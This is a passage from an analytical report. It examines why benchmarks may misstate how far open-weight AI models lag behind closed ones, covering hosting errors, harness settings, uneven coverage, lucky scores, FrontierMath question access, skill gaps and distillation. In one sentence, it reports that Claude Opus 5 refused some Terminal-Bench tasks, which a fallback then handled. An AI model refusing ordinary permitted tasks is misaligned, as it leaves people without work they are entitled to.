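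Quantization is harder to detect. It stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, which can make the answers worse. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's service for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may quantize models without disclosing it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) documents large differences between hosts of the same model in speed, context length and error handling, but does not measure the quality of the answers. The loss in quality from undisclosed quantization is therefore uncertain.

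Testers can check whether a host lowers a model's scores by running public benchmarks on it first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes such a check for DeepSeek-V3.2, which Epoch ran on Fireworks for data security. The model scored as well on public benchmarks there as on DeepSeek's own service, but Fireworks returned many errors during the FrontierMath run. Epoch therefore picked 100 problems at random from the easier tiers and retried each until it finished, which gives a fair score with a wider margin of error.

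Technical errors can lower closed models' scores too, which makes the lag look shorter. Epoch marked 3 of the 48 Tier 4 problems wrong for Gemini 3 Pro after at least ten failed retries. Grok 4 ran into errors on 8 of the 48, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong.

If a host loses some of a model's answers, the model's score falls by the same proportion. A model that would have scored 50% loses 8 points only if 16% of its answers go missing. Since November 2025, Epoch has by default accepted a FrontierMath run only if at most 2% of the questions fail. Failures within that limit would lower such a model's score by at most one point, or half a month of lag.

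Two of the sources showing a lag on private tests largely avoid outside hosts. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, checked its set-up against DeepSeek's own GPQA score, and still found a lag of eight months. ARC Prize's policy is to use an outside host for an open model only if the model's creator doesn't offer its own service. Open models still score well below closed ones on ARC-AGI-2, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

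### Test settings

Epoch and The Decoder both mention a 23-point difference on tau-bench alongside the hosting results, but it comes from how the tester's software communicates with the model. The Chinese developer MiniMax (2025) reported it for its open-weight model M2, which alternates between reasoning and using tools. M2 works best when its earlier reasoning is included in the input at each step, but OpenAI's Chat Completions, the interface most testing software uses, has no way to send that reasoning back.

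M2 scored 87 on Tau², a later version of tau-bench, when it could see its earlier reasoning and 64 when it couldn't. Removing that reasoning lowered its score by 12.6 points on the web-search test BrowseComp, 7.8 on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax has a commercial interest in this result because it recommends its own service as the remedy. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and anyone with the weights can check it.

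This fault may affect open models more than closed ones. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's finding that its models gain up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when testers use its newer interface. However, M2's loss on that benchmark was similar, and Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's models on Tau², where M2 lost the most.

The harness also affects scores. On SWE-bench Verified, changing it moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, and Epoch found that harnesses affect weaker models more. If a tester's harness suited neither model, the open one might lose about four points more than the closed one, which would add two months to the measured lag at 2 points a month. The effect should be much smaller on tests without tools. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and settings, but the test has only 198 questions, so chance could explain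 that range.

ARC-AGI-2 normally gives models no tools, but a harness can raise their scores substantially. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize lists such results in a separate category. Mixing the two categories would make the best closed models appear to reach 54% earlier than they did without a harness, and so make open models look further behind.

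Some test settings favor particular closed models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI allowed a fallback on Anthropic's servers to take over when Claude Opus 5 refused a task. Gradient reports that Opus 5 scored 84.6% this way and 81.3% when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures. Kimi K3 scored 80.9% in the same harness, so the fallback accounts for most of its 3.7-point deficit.

Other test settings favor open models. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran all of K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than testers give Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This would make the lag look shorter on scores that Moonshot reported itself. But self-reported scores on simple tests are probably not inflated in general, since Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores closely match its independent runs.

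Using the same settings for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Epoch AI leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) empty for every model and uses each service's default temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A model like M2 would still lose points if the common interface dropped its reasoning. A better check is to run each model in both a common harness and the one its developer recommends, then calculate the lag from each set of scores.

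### Uneven coverage and lucky scores

Independent testers run more closed models than open ones, which could add about two months to the private lag, as calculated earlier.

The gaps in coverage exist partly for practical reasons. ARC Prize chooses which models to test and spends at most $10,000 on a run. Its rules also require commercial services to earn more than $10 million a month, partly because it believes a large customer base discourages developers from overfitting. Smaller open developers may not meet that requirement. Epoch AI attributes much of the delay for open models to the work of finding a host that can reproduce known scores.

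Even if no important model is missing, testing more closed models than open ones gives the closed group more chances of a lucky score. Suppose eight closed and two open models would each average 50% over many runs, and luck moves a single run by about 3 points either way. The best closed score will be about 54.3 on average, and the best open score about 51.7. The closed models look 2.6 points stronger, which adds 1.3 months to the measured lag if scores rise 2 points a month. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the model that first reaches a level is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

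ARC Prize's results are especially vulnerable to luck because it publishes a single run for each setting and often tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort, each of which is another chance for a lucky score. But *PotARCin* (2026) reports two runs of GPT-5.4 on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that solved 185 and 188 puzzles, with only 146 solved in both. This suggests that total scores can be steadier than results on individual puzzles, though two runs are too few to measure the noise.

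The winner's curse also lengthens the lag on public tests, so it explains part of the four-month difference between the private and public lags only if it is stronger on private tests. It may well be, since Epoch reduces noise on GPQA Diamond, a public test, by averaging 16 runs per model, but the effect on the difference is probably less than a month. Testers could remove most of the effect by rerunning the first closed and the first open model to reach each level and using only the second score.

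### Closed models' access to private questions

A private test is fair only if every developer has the same access to its questions. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. It has the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of about 50. It can also see part of Tier 4, the hardest set, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that it kept access to part of the benchmark after the corrections of June 2026. No other developer has this access. OpenAI has agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders can't verify that it complies.

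Epoch AI can compare OpenAI's models on the two parts. It reports the numbers for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and those for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

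On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out problems. If contamination caused the whole difference, the model's overall score of 50% would be 8 points too high. But the difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it could be chance, and Epoch AI does not consider it significant. The same uncertainty means that fairly large inflation can't be ruled out. The comparison could also miss some contamination, because OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems in these tiers and could have worked out the answers.

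On Tier 4 both models did about 30 points better on the held-out problems. A difference this large suggests that the held-out problems are easier, so some inflation on the harder ones could go unnoticed, even though Epoch AI was right to describe the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". It would help to test models from developers without access, such as Gemini and Claude. If they also do 30 points better on the held-out problems, those problems are easier, but if they do 40 points better, OpenAI's models probably benefited from their access.

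Any effect on the lag is limited by how soon another developer reached the same score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4, so the closed frontier had reached those scores by then even without OpenAI's models. The distortion could be larger at higher scores, where OpenAI's models led by more.

ARC Prize sends its semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles to the companies that run the models. It requires them not to retain the data but acknowledges that some may leak over time. To detect leaks, it compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. If models' advantage on the public puzzles shrinks, the semi-private ones may have leaked. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize expects the two scores to be within 3 points of each other even without a leak, so this check is of little use there.

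Developers can also train on the public puzzles, which ARC Prize publishes for that purpose. *PotARCin* cites reports that OpenAI trained o3, and Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6, on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues observed that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour codes in its reasoning without being given them. This suggests that its training included many ARC puzzles, but not that Google had seen the secret ones. Open developers can train on the same public puzzles, so doing so lengthens the lag only if closed developers do it more.

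ARC Prize also exposes questions to the developers of open models, because it normally tests those models through their creators' services. But the foundation keeps a separate, fully private set that it never sends to model developers. Testers could run an open-weight model on this set offline, but could not test a closed one without exposing the questions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the same split for the newer version of the benchmark. Recalculating the private lag from only WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's test would avoid the problems with both FrontierMath and the ARC puzzles.

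### Real differences in skill

Open models may score lower on some private tests because those tests cover work their developers have not trained them to do. In that case, the private lag is accurate for that work, and attributing its difference from the public lag to overfitting would be a mistake.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suggests why open models might score low on private tests. Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. According to Lambert, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and data, and the companies trailing them, often Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount. This lets open models catch up on established tasks such as coding, where GitHub also supplies plenty of public data. Data for accounting, law and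 healthcare is more often private, and Lambert expects open models to struggle in these fields, though he says the evidence is "very limited".

He also estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months. If he is right, the lag in a new field would start long and shrink as environments become cheaper, which matches Doubleword's figures for coding. Newer private tests would then show a longer lag than older public ones even if no developer had overfitted. Lambert also denies that overfitting fully explains Chinese developers' position.

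Vals AI's results for Kimi K3 mostly fit this account, since the model's large deficits were in law, medicine and tax. Gradient adds that K3 scored 18.4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's test of factual accuracy, which penalises made-up answers. Gradient, an investor, estimates that the leading companies spend $10 to $15 billion a year or more on experts' reasoning. If that is even roughly right, open developers will find it hard to match that spending.

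Other results don't fit as well. K3 came first on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, by a wide margin in the share of tasks completed without any fault, though thezvi, who reports this, wants someone to double-check it. He also mentions that K3 performed about as well on DeepSec, a private security test, as GPT-5.5, a closed model only three months older. K3's weakness in law may depend on the kind of legal work, and private tests don't always show a long lag.

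Comparing scores on public and private tests of the same field, as done earlier for hacking and software engineering, helps separate skill from overfitting. Nobody has published a pair of tests in law, medicine or tax that would show whether K3 does better on the public version.

### Distillation

A developer distils a model by training another one on its outputs. This needn't inflate scores if the open model gains a real skill, such as learning to solve new mathematics problems by imitating Claude. But distillation can lead to overfitting if the developer asks the closed model mainly for solutions to benchmark-like tasks, or if the closed model passes on benchmark answers it has memorized. In either case the open model would score better on public tests than on new ones, and the lag measured on public tests would be too short.

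Distillation can also produce uneven skills. K3 may be weaker at hacking than at coding because Anthropic's filters limit what others can copy from Claude.

Apart from the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable, the evidence from 2026 is mostly informed opinion. thezvi believes that K3 is partly distilled, probably largely from Fable, but that distillation is "nothing close to the whole story". His best guess is that K3 is six months behind overall. He thinks its post-training (the later stage, which teaches a model to reason and follow instructions) is closer to the frontier than its pretraining on general text, partly because of distillation. He also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places the quality of K3's pretraining about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Allowing for some other advantages, Greenblatt estimates that K3 is about eight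 months behind.

If K3's post-training is closer to the frontier, its benchmark scores may overstate its general ability, because post-training teaches the skills that benchmarks test. But neither estimate measures how many points distillation added to K3's scores. Moonshot also had little time to distill Fable 5, which Anthropic released only weeks before K3, though Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

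Lambert thinks people who treat distillation as the main reason for Chinese progress overlook the importance of reinforcement learning environments. Cloutier and colleagues give distillation more weight, as one of the ways other developers copy each advance by a leading company. These views are compatible, since a developer could both distil a model and buy environments.

Correcting the lag doesn't require knowing whether a model picked up the old answers from the web or from another model, because a replication on a fresh test set would detect the inflation either way. It would rightly not count real skills gained through distillation as inflation. Distillation matters more for forecasting, because open models might fall further behind if closed developers found a way to stop it.

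### The lag on real work

All these explanations except real skill differences and distillation could mean that private tests overstate the lag. Private tests could also understate it, because they still consist mostly of well-defined tasks that a program can score. Developers train on tasks of that kind, so even a test whose questions they have never seen may overstate their models' abilities.

Lambert says that in practice open models handle long contexts less well than closed ones, and that he has to restart their sessions more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. But his main example of a model with excellent benchmarks and little use in agents is a closed one, Google's Gemini 3. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate the usefulness of both open and closed models, and this changes the lag only if they overstate it more for one group than for the other.

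Another reason is that people who download a model don't get everything behind its reported scores. Gradient notes that Moonshot and Z.ai are keeping more of their harnesses and hosting methods private. Vals AI's Terminal-Bench score for K3 was 7.4 points lower than Moonshot's. Someone who runs K3's weights with other software may get a result closer to Vals AI's, and may be further behind the closed frontier than Moonshot's figures suggest.

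Hosting errors are also part of the lag that customers experience, though a tester who wants to know what the weights can do should exclude them. Li and colleagues argue that a business uses a service, meaning a particular model on a particular host at a particular time. If the host cuts off long answers, the business gets worse performance than a careful tester measured.

None of this evidence measures the lag in months. RedMonk's estimate of five to eight months comes closest, but it is a judgment. To measure the lag, companies would have to give a series of closed models and the newest open ones the same unpublished tasks from their own work, and have specialists grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

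The table lists the explanations. Sizes in months assume that the closed frontier gains 2 points a month.

| Explanation | Effect on the measured lag | Likely size | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor hosting | Private lag looks too long | Half a month or less if at most 2% of answers fail; many months on a bad host; unknown for quantization | Run public tests on the same host and on the developer's service |
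| Test settings | Usually too long, but maximum effort makes open models look closer | About 2 months on tests with tools; possibly more if the software drops earlier reasoning | Run each model in a common harness and in its developer's |
| Missing open models | Too long | Up to about 2 months | Test the missing models or reject the affected levels |
| Lucky first scores | Too long on both kinds of test | About 1 month, and less for the private–public difference | Rerun the first model to reach each level |
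| Closed developers' access to questions | Private lag looks too long | Unknown; up to 8 points for GPT-5.4 Pro on FrontierMath if the whole difference is real | Compare held-out questions, and include developers without access |
| Real differences in skill | Private lag is right for the fields it covers, but the difference is not overfitting | Could be most of the four months | Compare public and private tests of the same field |
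| Distillation | Public lag looks too short if the model copied answers rather than skills | Not measured | Write fresh questions |
| Real work is harder than tests | Private lag looks too short | Not measured | Grade unpublished jobs from businesses without naming the models |
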